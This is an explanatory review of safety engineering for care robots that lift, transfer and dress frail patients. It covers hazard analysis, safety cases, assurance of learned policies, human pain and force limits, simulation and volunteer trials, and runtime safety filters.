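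The methods also don't show how often anything will go wrong. According to Guiochet, the likelihood of a deviation is usually too complex to estimate or impossible to obtain, and the MammoBot ratings describe only how serious and immediate the consequences would be. An analyst can therefore establish that an early release would be dangerous without knowing whether it will happen once in 100 transfers or once in 100,000. For Mrs Barrow, those rates would mean about 15 early releases a year or one in 68 years. Estimating the actual rate requires tests and records of use.

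### Stopping while holding someone

MammoBot has two kinds of stop. A protective stop, which the patient can trigger by voice, halts movement but leaves the system's monitoring on. An emergency stop immediately disables the motors. If a robot disabled its motors while carrying Mrs Barrow, only locking brakes in its arms would keep it from dropping her.

The MammoBot team requires the robot to adopt a relaxed, low-force posture after a fault or interruption, before anyone steps in. This works because the patient is already seated and staff can take over within seconds, but it wouldn't work while a robot was lifting someone.

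Before the MIRAS robot starts helping someone to stand, its battery must have enough charge to finish the job and to help the person sit down again. Its controller has a separate "balance management" mode for a patient who becomes unsteady, so stopping isn't its only response.

The equivalent for Mrs Barrow would be to check before each lift that the robot has enough reserve power to put her down. Slowly lowering her to the bed is a safe state only while she is above it. Above the wheelchair, the robot would lower her onto the seat instead. The gap between them is the most dangerous part because there is nothing safe to lower her onto, so placing the chair close to the bed is a safety measure. A carer also needs some way to lower her by hand if the robot can't.

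### When the user ignores the robot

Some safeguards work only if a person responds. If a robot's only protection against a hazard is to warn the user, that protection fails once the user stops listening. Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, link a robot's ability to reduce risk to its "social credibility", a measure of how socially effective it is.

*How a Robot’s Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, by Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, reports a small test of this idea. Thirty people solved Sudoku puzzles in a furnished house while a robot interrupted them with four warnings, for example that the oven was on. The robot was polite to about half of them. With the others, it came too close, approached from behind and spoke abruptly.

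Menon's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* reports that 79% of people with the polite robot responded to the oven warning, compared with 50% of those with the rude one. When the robot warned for a second time that power sockets were on, 71% and 31% responded. These percentages fit groups of 14 and 16 better than the stated 15 and 15, so the socket result probably means that ten people responded to the polite robot and five to the rude one. Menon calls the findings trends, and they are too weak to predict how often a warning would fail in a care home.

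Still, the rude robot got its lowest response when it repeated a warning, and Mrs Barrow's robot would repeat its instructions at every transfer. Suppose it tells her to keep her arm in and asks the nurse to confirm that she has. A cautious analyst would assume that one day Mrs Barrow will ignore the instruction and the nurse will confirm without looking. It would be better to require the robot to check the position of her arm itself and not lift until her arm is clear.

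Hazards that analysts rate as mere annoyances are worth reassessing. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warn that repeated annoyances can make users lose trust in the robot, and any safety function that relies on the user's attention may then stop working.

### A small safety case

*Human-robot interactions* (Do Hoang, Guiochet and colleagues, 2012) uses the results of a HAZOP-UML analysis as the starting point for a safety case. In Mrs Barrow's safety case, three narrower claims could support the overall claim that the robot is acceptably safe for moving her with a trained carer in the room. Each narrower claim needs an argument explaining why the evidence supports it.

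| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arms stay under her until she is secure | Seat and brake sensors can each block the release | Test releases with a slumped mannequin, an off-centre one and failed sensors | Once seated, she can stay upright |
| A power cut does not leave her hanging | A reserve battery can lower her from any point in the lift | Power cuts at every stage with a load equal to her weight | She can tolerate a slow descent |
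| The robot's hands do not trap her weak arm | The learned policy locates the arm correctly in the positions in which she lies | Tests on recordings of people with one-sided weakness | She still moves like the people in the recordings |

The argument matters because evidence can be plentiful but irrelevant. A thousand successful releases would barely support the first claim if the mannequin sat up straight every time. *Safety analysis and justification of human-robot interactions* also automatically assesses how much confidence to place in the argument for a walking rehabilitation robot.

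### Where the learned policy enters

The claim about Mrs Barrow's weak arm depends on a learned policy, which engineers cannot check by reading its rules. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for this part of a safety case. Developers first work out how the learned component could contribute to a hazard. They turn this into measurable requirements, then collect suitable data, train the model, verify it on data not used for training, and test it inside the whole system.

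A safety requirement such as "don't trap her arm" is too vague to test a network against. A testable version might be "locate her elbow to within 2 cm, with or without a blanket over it". The data then have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure that might work much less well for women because 93.6% of its training data came from men. Robot datasets that include few frail people have the same weakness.

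AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a car's pedestrian braking system and counts 34 items of safety evidence. AMLAS also covers only the learned component. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, the same York programme later published a companion method, SACE, for the safety case of a whole autonomous system.

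AMLAS was written mainly for models trained on a fixed set of examples, whereas AIREC's lifting policy learned by trial and error in simulation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of training. Plans for training, testing and independent verification replace the fixed datasets, and the simulator has to reproduce the real world accurately and cover the conditions of use. By that standard, AIREC's simulator could not support a claim about torn skin. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination in at least 60% of attempts, so the adapted method has not yet been applied to a task like lifting a person.

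AMLAS also requires developers to monitor their key assumptions while the system is in use. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car's pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. Developers must also repeat the deployment checks whenever they update the component, which is a problem for a robot that keeps learning on site.

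If Mrs Barrow's condition worsens, the first assumption to fail will probably be that she moves and responds like the person the designers had in mind. A second stroke could leave her unable to sit upright, even with the bed, motors and software unchanged. The robot would then release her once its sensors confirmed that her weight was in the right place, and she could slide out of the chair a moment later.

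Changes in her condition are harder to monitor than daylight. The robot might detect that she was pushing less with her good arm, but it would have difficulty detecting that her skin had become thinner or that she no longer understood "keep still". *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care*, a journal's call for papers, asks for more research on how a user's progressive condition affects safety. Until sensors can reliably detect such changes, a nurse would have to reassess her regularly and after every illness, and have the authority to stop using the robot. These checks have to happen before the robot picks her up because, unlike the car, it cannot simply hand over control in the middle of a lift.

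## Measurements of the force that frail bodies can bear

A safety function that limits how hard a robot may squeeze Mrs Barrow needs a numerical limit, and ISO 13482 leaves the maker to find one. The best-known limits are for factory robots. In 2016 ISO issued ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work close to people. It lists the maximum pressure that a robot may exert on each of 29 points of the body. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO moved these limits unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications.

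### The study behind the table

The table's limits for squeezing come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, completed in 2014 for the DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance. The DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A machine pressed a small probe against each test point on the body with steadily rising force until the volunteer felt pain.

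Volunteers' pain thresholds varied widely. At the chewing muscle, the median volunteer felt pain at a peak pressure of 66 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²). Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The most sensitive tenth felt pain at 34 N/cm² or less, and the least sensitive tenth at 182 or more. ISO set its limit at the third quartile, which is 110 N/cm² for this muscle, so about three in four volunteers felt slight pain at the limit.

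However, slight pain rarely came with injury, as the Mainz team recorded only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concluded that the thresholds were safe limits for healthy people but the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

Even for healthy people, studies differ on how much pressure causes pain. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) report that the Fraunhofer IFF research institute repeated the Mainz procedure on a control group of 11. The forces that caused pain were similar in the two studies, but the pressures that caused pain over soft tissue were far lower in the Fraunhofer tests.

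| Body point | ISO/TS 15066, squeeze (N/cm²) | Behrens and Pliske, squeeze (N/cm²) | Squeeze with a blunt surface (N) | Impact with a blunt surface (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 110 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Forearm muscle | 190 | 60 | 100 | 170 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Thigh muscle | 250 | 80 | 160 | 220 |
| Middle of shin | 220 | 210 | 150 | 270 |

The last two columns are also Fraunhofer results. Since the forces agreed, the difference in pressure probably comes from how each team processed its sensor readings. Eleven people is a small group, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men and got results much closer to Fraunhofer's than to those from Mainz. Behrens and Pliske strongly recommended that standards adopt the lower values, but ISO kept the higher ones in 2025.

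### Impacts and squeezes

ISO/TS 15066 treats a contact shorter than half a second as an impact and allows it at least twice the force or pressure of a squeeze, because tissue tolerates a short load better. The Fraunhofer team tested this by swinging a weighted pendulum at volunteers, a little faster each time, until they said "stop". The force limit for an impact was 70% higher than for a squeeze on the forearm but only a third higher on the abdomen, so doubling the squeeze limit for the abdomen would allow too much force.

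A robot's controller also needs to know how fast the arm may move. Zanella and colleagues derive this by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring, the soft tissue, between them. The tissue absorbs energy until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. If that peak must not exceed F, the highest safe speed is

v = F × √((1/m_robot + 1/m_person) / k)

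where k is the stiffness of the tissue and the masses are those that effectively take part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm 2 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 20 kg and Mrs Barrow's forearm is trapped against the bed rail, it cannot recoil and behaves like an infinitely heavy object. The safe speed then falls to less than a third of the speed for a free arm. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification does not explicitly cover this trapped case in its speed formula, though it is a common one in a bed with rails.

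### The same force through a pad and an edge

Suppose the robot presses its padded forearm against Mrs Barrow's forearm with 80 N, about the weight of 8 kg. If the contact patch is 10 cm by 4 cm, the pressure is 80 ÷ 40 = 2 N/cm². That is about one ninety-fifth of the ISO limit of 190 N/cm², and the force is also below Fraunhofer's limit of 100 N for blunt surfaces.

If the padding slips and the same 80 N passes through the edge of a plastic cover, 2 cm long and 3 mm wide, the average pressure is 80 ÷ 0.6 = 133 N/cm². This is still within the ISO limit, but it is more than twice the 60 N/cm² that Behrens and Pliske recommend. The limits apply to peak pressure, which would be higher than this average.

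Even the padded contact may hurt if the robot wraps its hand around her arm and holds on. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* compares the ISO limits with experiments in which cuffs squeezed a limb from all sides. Healthy people began to feel pain at 16 to 34 kilopascals (kPa), and people with chronic pain at about 10 to 18 kPa. The padded contact's pressure of 2 N/cm² equals 20 kPa, so a grip at that pressure could hurt a patient even though it easily passes the factory test.

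### Older and ill people

Research on pain gives no single factor for correcting the limits for age. *Age changes in pain perception* (Lautenbacher, Peters and colleagues, 2017) pooled 31 studies and found that older people generally need a stronger stimulus before they feel pain, especially when the stimulus is heat. The results for pressure conflict. *Age-related changes in pain sensitivity in healthy humans* (2017) found that older adults felt pressure pain sooner than younger ones. *Age-associated changes in multimodal pain perception* found practically no difference, with average thresholds of 160 N for older adults and 164 N for younger ones.

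These studies also provide little evidence about someone as ill as Mrs Barrow. Lautenbacher and colleagues excluded studies of patients and of people taking drugs that alter pain. *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values* (Waller, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives norms for "older" adults, but its 212 participants were pain-free and no older than 70.

More accurate pain thresholds for 82-year-olds would not be enough to set safe limits for them. Pain limits protect healthy workers because pain comes well before injury. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) cites early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load that first causes pain. Mrs Barrow's thin skin may leave no such margin, so she could be injured before she feels pain, even if her pain threshold is the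 same as a metalworker's.

Mrs Barrow may also feel no pain. A stroke can dull sensation on the weak side, and diabetes or a spinal cord injury can remove it from the feet or legs. The Fraunhofer volunteers held a switch that they could use to make the squeezing probe recoil as soon as they felt pain. A stop button wouldn't protect her in this way if she couldn't feel the robot crushing her arm.

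*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* reports that skin stiffens with age and in conditions such as diabetes, so friction produces more stress in it. Osteoporosis and the loss of bone mineral that often follows paralysis both weaken bones, and some exoskeleton users have suffered fractures. A pain limit measured on a healthy shin can't be used to estimate the force that would break a fragile one.

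### Injury within the pressure limits

Pressure acts straight into the skin, whereas *shear* acts along it. For example, dragging a patient up the bed causes shear when the bone moves but the skin stays behind. Behrens and colleagues measured force in only one direction in the squeezing tests, so they could not link shear to pain.

Suppose the robot slides a padded arm under a patient's hips and the pressure over the bone peaks at 10 N/cm², less than a twentieth of the ISO limit of 210 N/cm² for the pelvic bone. If the coefficient of friction between pad and skin is 0.5, the skin will stick to the pad until the shear stress reaches half the pressure, which is 5 N/cm² or 50 kPa.

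A robot that kept up the 50 kPa pull throughout a five-minute transfer would meet every pressure limit but exceed the best available curve for shear. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes how researchers derived this curve from friction blisters on volunteers and on pigskin. It allows about 40 to 45 kPa for three minutes and 25 to 30 kPa for 23 minutes. The curve is probably too generous for Mrs Barrow, since pigskin is considerably thicker than human skin. It also concerns blisters that form over minutes, whereas a single quick drag can tear fragile skin.

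The harm from pressure also depends on how long it lasts. The ISO table separates contacts shorter than half a second from all longer ones, so it sets the same limit for a squeeze of two seconds and one of two hours. But pressure at half the pain threshold becomes painful within minutes, and pressure that lasts for hours can deprive tissue of blood and cause a pressure injury. If Mrs Barrow weighs 60 kg and rests on 600 cm² of padding, the average pressure is about 1 N/cm², so a faulty robot could hold her still all afternoon without coming near the limit.

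Leverage can break a bone even when the pressure on the skin is low. If a robot pushes sideways on a patient's ankle with 40 N through a 20 cm² pad, the pressure is 2 N/cm². But when her knee is bent at a right angle, the ankle is about 40 cm from the line of the thigh bone, so the push twists that bone with a torque of 16 N·m. Moving the pad halfway up the shin would halve the torque and leave the pressure unchanged. The robot's maker therefore has to limit torque separately from pressure. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* suggests starting from the torques that therapists apply when they train patients to walk, but warns that patients may tolerate less than healthy people.

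### ISO's tests for skin and contact

ISO/TR 23482-1, the technical report on test methods for ISO 13482, is closer to what care requires than the factory table is. It includes tests of collision injury and of how well a mobile robot controls its force during intended and unintended contact (ISO, 2020). For robots that strap onto the body, it adds a test with artificial tissue and a method for inspecting damage to substitute skin.

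In the skin test, testers fix pigskin to a dummy limb and have a machine rub it with a cuff as the robot would in normal use. They then examine the skin under a microscope. The report also adopts the shear curve. The skin test improves on pressing a probe straight into a muscle, but it is designed for straps and cuffs, so the maker of a robot that slides its arms under a person would have to adapt it. Skin from a healthy pig is also a poor substitute for the skin of an 82-year-old.

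ISO advised care in using the tests because few laboratories had tried them and nobody had formally compared results between laboratories. Its robotics committee now has a working group on biomechanical data and ways to validate physical contact between people and robots. A future revision of ISO/TS 15066, which is due to keep the same number, could include newer measurements.

### Missing measurements

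The most useful missing figure for Mrs Barrow's robot is the combination of pressure, shear and time that injures thin, aged skin. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* found that little is known about how much continuous force patients can safely bear. Recent cuff experiments lasted only 60 seconds, and the shear tests with a cuff measured the total pull but not where it was concentrated. The review also found no validated way for developers to measure what a robot does to a patient's bones and joints.

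Ethics committees have good reason to be cautious about filling these gaps with experiments on patients. Even with healthy volunteers, the Fraunhofer team began with arms and legs and moved on to the head and trunk only after finding that pain came well before serious injury. Its doctors ruled out the neck because a blow there might make someone lose consciousness, so Behrens and Pliske estimated the neck's limits from the chewing muscle. Design World reports that the impact tests had to stop at the first swelling, bruising or pain. Because of this rule, the tests cannot establish the force at which injury begins.

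Even that rule might not protect Mrs Barrow, because the first sign of harm could be a torn forearm that takes weeks to heal. She would gain nothing from the test herself, and she might not understand what she was agreeing to. Data from corpses and animals can't easily replace such a test, because Behrens and colleagues found that the data often come from tests with loads heavy enough to kill.

A less risky approach would be to measure the care that patients already receive. Researchers have put thin pressure-sensing mats in beds and wheelchairs for years. With similar sensors between a nurse's hands and a patient's skin, they could record the forces of ordinary transfers and check the skin afterwards. Robot makers would then have a range of forces that frail people have borne and know how often those forces caused harm, though not the exact force at which skin tears.

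## Learned controllers tested in simulation, on mannequins and with volunteers

Even if a manufacturer knew exactly how much force Mrs Barrow's body could bear, it would still have to show that a learned policy stays within that limit. Developers can't responsibly use a half-trained policy on patients, so they start training in simulation, where a fall hurts no one. Some then test the policy on a mannequin, and a few go on to test it with healthy volunteers.

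### How a humanoid learned not to throw people

AIREC, the 35-joint humanoid, has been tested on a mannequin but not yet with volunteers. In simulation, its baseline policies were rewarded mainly for getting the person to the wheelchair, and on the long transfer most threw the person or carried them by the ankles. Miller and colleagues saw similar results on a shorter transfer, with the wheelchair close to the bed. Five training runs produced five different ways of moving the person, and the typical ones included throwing and lifting by one thigh or by the head.

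The researchers matched eight points on the robot, including its chest, upper arms and forearms, with five points on the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. They added the distances between matched points to the policy's inputs and increased its reward as those distances shrank, so the robot learned to hold the person with its whole upper body.

They also multiplied the reward for moving the person by a "gate", a number between 0 and 1:

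gate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3)/k))

Here d is the largest distance, in metres, between the robot's hands and forearms and their matched points on the person, and k sets how sharply the gate reduces the transport reward as d grows. If k were 0.05, the policy would receive 88% of that reward at a distance of 20 cm, half at 30 cm and less than 2% at 50 cm. A policy that threw the person towards the wheelchair would therefore receive almost no transport reward once they had left the robot's arms.

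The third change was to add a rough path of 100 waypoints for the person's body to pass in order, coming within 25 cm of each. Without it, the reward encouraged the robot to head straight for the wheelchair even when an obstacle was in the way. The policy followed the path early in training and later drifted away from it.

Some loopholes needed separate fixes. When the policy received reward at every moment for accurate placement, it rushed to the wheelchair to accumulate more reward and placed the person less precisely. The researchers then rewarded only improvement in placement, so arriving early no longer increased the total reward. The simulated wheelchair also could not move, and some policies pushed on it hard enough to tip a real one. The researchers enlarged the chair's outline in the simulator, which kept the robot clear of it.

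These changes influence what the policy tends to learn, but they don't forbid any behavior. The guidance makes up only about 5–10% of the total score, and Miller and colleagues stress that the policy is free to depart from it. Even in successful runs, the robot held the person in different ways. On the short transfer, it put its right hand around the left thigh in one run and around the upper calf in others. The researchers regard this as a minor variation, but it might matter for someone with fragile bones, because a sideways push on the lower leg twists the thigh bone.

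To imitate spasms and tremors, the researchers also trained a policy while random forces of 300 to 500 N struck the simulated person's chest. The policy learned to wrap a hand over the person's shoulder and hold the body closer, which is a sensible way to avoid dropping someone. But the score did not measure how hard the robot squeezed, so a policy could learn a secure hold that bruises Mrs Barrow every time.

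### From the simulator to a mannequin

The physical test took place in a replica bedroom with a hospital bed and a standard wheelchair. AIREC lifted a plastic training mannequin, 155 cm tall and weighing 15 kg, carried it to the wheelchair, put it down and let go. It did this with the wheelchair in two different positions. As far as Miller and colleagues know, no humanoid robot had done this before without a person intervening.

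In the hardware test, however, the robot only replayed joint movements that the researchers had saved from running the policy in simulation. They played the movements back at a third of the training speed because the real motors responded differently from the simulated ones. The policy could not react if the mannequin slipped, so the test did not cover the ability to react, which is the main reason for using a learned policy on an unpredictable person.

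The same recording did not always succeed, and Miller and colleagues give no success rate. AIREC also often stopped itself while lowering the mannequin, because the load and the precise movements pushed several joints close to their limits. The researchers could not solve this problem. They fairly describe the result as showing that the learned strategy is physically possible.

If Mrs Barrow weighs 60 kg, the mannequin weighed a quarter as much. Even the simulated people weighed only 11 to 33 kg, because AIREC can carry at most about 35 kg. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away, along with the robot's own 25 kg arm, takes about 375 N·m of torque at each shoulder, but AIREC's shoulders are rated at 220 N·m.

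Their figure seems to put the person's whole weight on each shoulder, since 75 kg × 10 N/kg × 0.5 m is 375 N·m. If the two arms shared the weight equally, each shoulder would need about 250 N·m for a 50 kg person and 275 N·m for Mrs Barrow. AIREC still falls short of these torques, but stronger motors exist.

A typical neural network comes with no certificate, meaning no proof that a small change in the situation won't produce an unsafe movement. A policy might lift the same patient well a hundred times and then move quite differently because her elbow was two centimetres further out. More successful lifts would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

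### A simulated person who takes part

A robot that has only handled passive bodies, such as mannequins, may work against a person getting up from a chair, who leans forward, pushes with their legs and holds on. Recordings of robots lifting real people are scarce and risky to collect, so in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained a second policy to act as the care recipient.

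The researchers recorded the movements of six participants, with 12 demonstrations for each task. They then trained a simulated person, rewarding it for movements that another network could not distinguish from the recordings, for varying these movements, and for taking part in the task. A scripted robot that was given the simulated person's exact position then helped it in many simulated attempts. The researchers kept 957 successful demonstrations of helping someone to stand and 589 of lifting and moving someone. They trained a robot policy for each task to imitate these demonstrations using only camera data and the robot's own joint positions.

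They tested each finished policy on 300 new simulated cases. The robot got the person standing in 95.7% of them. When it had to lift and move the person, it reached a valid position for the lift in 90.0% of cases but completed the task in only 74.0%. At least 16 attempts in every hundred therefore failed after the robot had reached a valid position, when a real person might already have been off the seat. At Mrs Barrow's rate of 1,460 transfers a year, a 26% failure rate would mean about 380 failures.

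To check that the simulated person needed help, the researchers reran 60 successful stands and stopped the robot's lift partway. The person failed to stand in all 60 reruns. The researchers also varied the person's strength, and a policy trained at both full and quarter strength succeeded more often than one trained only at full strength (95.7% against 90.3%), although the results varied enough between test groups that the gap could be smaller.

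The simulated person is still easier to assist than Mrs Barrow, because it learned to cooperate and she might forget what the robot is doing and push it away. Reducing the strength of the whole body doesn't reproduce a stroke, which weakens one side. The movements also varied by only about 5 degrees per joint between attempts. The lifting task requires the person to put both feet on the robot's footrests and grip a handle behind it.

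On a real manikin, the policy for standing did not reliably raise the robot's arms high enough. The researchers retrained it on five real demonstrations, just over six minutes of data, and then used it to help one able-bodied volunteer stand. The robot moved slowly, and an operator held an emergency stop. The robot did not directly regulate the force it applied under the volunteer's arms, so the test provides little evidence about how those forces would affect thin skin.

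### Volunteers in dressing trials

Dressing robots have been tested with more people than lifting robots, probably because pulling on a sleeve is less dangerous than lifting someone. The policy in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* dressed 12 volunteers aged 21 to 39 while they moved their arms, for example to scratch their head or reach for a pocket. Over 168 trials it covered an average of 85% of the arm. The researchers chose large movements to stand in for tremors, spasticity and shifts in posture, but a healthy volunteer copying a video, unlike someone having a spasm, can stop when the sleeve catches.

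*Dressing in Motion* tested seven methods with nine volunteers, running 36 trials of each method (252 in total). The new policy got the sleeve on in 89% of trials. The paper gives this figure for all 252 trials, but only 36 of them used the new policy, so it probably means 32 successes out of 36. In a separate test, the policy began to fail when volunteers swung their arms by 80 cm or more nearly once a second.

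The first study stopped a trial if the force reached 18 N, and the second stopped at 120 N. The higher limit exceeds the 100 N that Behrens and Pliske recommend for a blunt squeeze on a healthy forearm, although some of the force measured at the robot's tool stretches the cloth rather than pressing on the skin. The 18 N limit is much more cautious, but that robot estimated force from the torques in its joints, and the researchers warn that such readings can be noisy.

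### Filters that correct a policy while it runs

Since tests can't cover every situation, some developers add a safety filter that checks each command before the robot carries it out. Wu and colleagues built one into E²-CARE, their system for care robots. The filter uses *control barrier functions*, which turn a safety rule into a number, h(x), where x describes the current positions of the robot, the person and nearby objects. The situation is safe when h(x) is zero or more.

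For a rule that the robot must stay at least 0.1 m from a person, h is the distance minus 0.1 m. The filter also limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how strictly the filter limits the hand's approach speed. Suppose Mrs Barrow is 0.3 m from the robot's hand and α is 2 per second. Then h is 0.2 m, and the hand may approach at up to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m/s. At a distance of 0.2 m the limit drops to 0.2 m/s, and at 0.1 m the hand may not approach at all. If the hand always moved as fast as the rule allowed, it would be 0.127 m from her after one second and would never quite reach 0.1 m.

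The filter calculates the joint speeds closest to the policy's command that satisfy every hard rule, such as keeping a minimum distance. It is allowed to break soft rules, such as not blocking someone's view of the television, but is designed to break them as little as possible. The calculation takes about 0.15 milliseconds. It doesn't depend on how the policy works, which is a big advantage when the policy is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

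The proof that h never falls below zero assumes that the person is standing still. Wu and colleagues calculate the change in h from the robot's movement alone, and rely on a detector that finds the person again about every four milliseconds. Suppose Mrs Barrow leans at a steady 0.1 m/s towards a hand that the controller keeps directing towards her. By the rule above, the gap would settle at about 5 cm, half the required minimum. If she moved at 0.3 m/s, the hand would touch her. A filter could allow for this by assuming a maximum speed for the person, but it would then keep the robot slower or further away.

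The filter also needs the person's location. Wu and colleagues say their guarantee covers the controller, while the safety of the whole system depends on accurate perception. They tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. The table gives the share of time that one robot arm met every rule.

| Simulated task | Full system | With perfect perception | Without the rules |
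|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding someone who is watching television | 96.1% | 100.0% | 34.8% |
| Feeding someone at a table with others | 90.0% | 95.2% | 35.8% |
| Combing the hair of someone watching television | 87.0% | 96.6% | 38.4% |
| Bathing someone on a bath chair | 75.2% | 83.1% | 33.6% |
| Bathing someone in bed | 65.9% | 73.5% | 41.6% |

The rules clearly help, but during a ten-minute bed bath the robot would still break at least one of them for almost three and a half minutes. The figures combine hard and soft rules, so a violation could range from blocking a view to coming too close. Better cameras would only partly fix this, because even with perfect perception the robot follows all the rules just 73.5% of the time in bed bathing. Missing rules may explain some of the remaining violations. A language model writes the soft rules for each task, and for bathing the system found only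 about 90% of the rules that human annotators had listed.

The tests with people covered only feeding and meal preparation, and each scenario had five volunteers aged 20 to 26. At the dining table, the volunteers rated the robot as safer with the rules than without them. These ratings help judge whether people would accept the robot, but a healthy young person's feeling of safety is weak evidence of the risk to an 82-year-old.

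### When touching is the task

The robot cannot keep a minimum distance when it has to bring food to the mouth, so Wu and colleagues switched to a different controller for that step of the feeding tests. This controller yielded to pressure, and the robot made an emergency stop if the force passed a set threshold. The distance guarantee therefore ended when contact began, but contact with Mrs Barrow's robot lasts for the whole lift.

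Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that overcautious distance rules can prevent useful contact. They define a safety margin for contact as 1 − F/F_max, where F is the contact force and F_max is the largest force the particular person can safely bear in the given situation. If the limit is 40 N and the robot presses with 30 N, the margin is 0.25. A negative margin means the robot has exceeded the limit.

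A barrier function can use force in place of distance. If the force limit is 40 N and the arm is pressing with 30 N, h is 10 N, and with α at 2 per second the force may rise by at most 20 N per second. The filter has to convert this into a limit on the arm's speed, which depends on how stiff the tissue is. If the tissue resists with 10 N for every millimetre of compression, the arm may press in at 2 mm per second. But if the tissue is twice as stiff as the filter assumes, the force will rise at 40 N per second, twice the permitted rate. Pagliarani and colleagues make the general point that such guarantees depend on the models of contact and injury behind them. The measurements needed to model someone like Mrs Barrow are largely missing.

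Research on this kind of filter is recent. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) found no earlier method that built safety measures directly into barrier functions for continuous contact that the robot uses, as in rehabilitation.

Another approach is to limit the robot's kinetic energy, which determines how hard it can strike. A limit on total kinetic energy also slows the arm when it moves sideways or backs away. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, limit only the energy of movement towards the expected contact. If the moving part of an arm behaves like an 8 kg mass and the limit is 0.16 J, the arm can approach at up to 0.2 m/s but retreat faster. In tests on a robot arm, this method allowed about four times the peak speed that an equal limit on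 total energy did.

The method assumes that the robot can predict where contact will occur. If Mrs Barrow rolled over and met the arm from the side, the limit would apply to the wrong direction. The method also can't prevent a slow squeeze, which involves almost no kinetic energy, so a lifting robot would need a separate force limit.

The dressing research shows how much the person's movement matters. In simulation, *Force-Modulated Visual Policy* compared its method with a filter that predicted the force of each proposed action and rejected those above a threshold. The garment got 37% of the way up the upper arm with the filter and 36% without it, while a policy that had learned to use force readings directly reached 64%. The researchers suggest that the filter's predictions worked poorly because the arm's next movement was unknown. These figures measure dressing progress, not force, so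 the filter may still have prevented some high forces.

### Checking a plan with a model

*Probabilistic model checking* covers a whole task, whereas filters check only a moment ahead. Engineers describe the task as a set of states with a probability for each step between them, and software calculates the exact chance of reaching a given state, such as a failed mission.

Researchers at York have used model checking to plan routes for a mobile care robot. In *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks*, Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues (2022) used it to predict where a person would walk in a simulated home, so that the robot could change its route. In the later version that Stefanakos describes, each stretch of a route has a length, a risk and a chance of getting through. Three stretches of hallway at 99% each give a 97% chance of success, so the robot might prefer them to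 a short cut through the kitchen at 90%. Before the robot sets off, model checking estimates the chance that it will complete its whole mission.

The team also tested the planner on a real TIAGo robot in a home-like setting, with people whose movements were more or less predictable. The estimate of success depends on predicting those movements well. Protection against collisions relies instead on the robot's sensors, which have to detect anyone who moves unexpectedly and stop the robot. This approach suits a robot fetching pasta, but it works less well during a lift, when stopping may be dangerous too.

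*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to a task that involves physical contact. The model has ten states, including a possible snag, a snag that gets worse unnoticed, a request for the user's help, and an abandoned task. One requirement, drawn from the hazard analysis by Delgado Bellamy and colleagues, is that the chance of abandoning the task stays below 10%.

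A simplified version shows how the check works. Suppose the garment snags in 20% of dressings, the robot detects 90% of snags, and it fixes 80% of those it detects. It abandons the task if it misses a snag or can't fix one, so the chance of abandoning is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 5.6%, which meets the requirement. If the garment snags in 40% of dressings, the chance doubles to 11.2% and the plan fails the check.

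The robot can update these probabilities as it works by combining its original estimate with what it has observed, giving recent events more weight. If Mrs Barrow's shoulder stiffened and snags became more common, the estimate would rise, and the robot could slow down, press less hard or stop. The software works out the formulas beforehand, so the robot only has to insert the new numbers.

The result can be no better than those numbers. If the robot misses snags, it will also undercount them. It can learn about discomfort from what the user says, but Mrs Barrow may not feel a tight sleeve on her weak side, or may not think to mention it. Rafiq and colleagues acknowledge that the model covers only snagging and leaves out the detailed physics of the robot's movements. Some of their thresholds are also far too loose for patients. One chart labels any chance below 50% of an unnoticed, worsening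 snag as a "safe zone", which would allow such a snag in almost half of all dressings.

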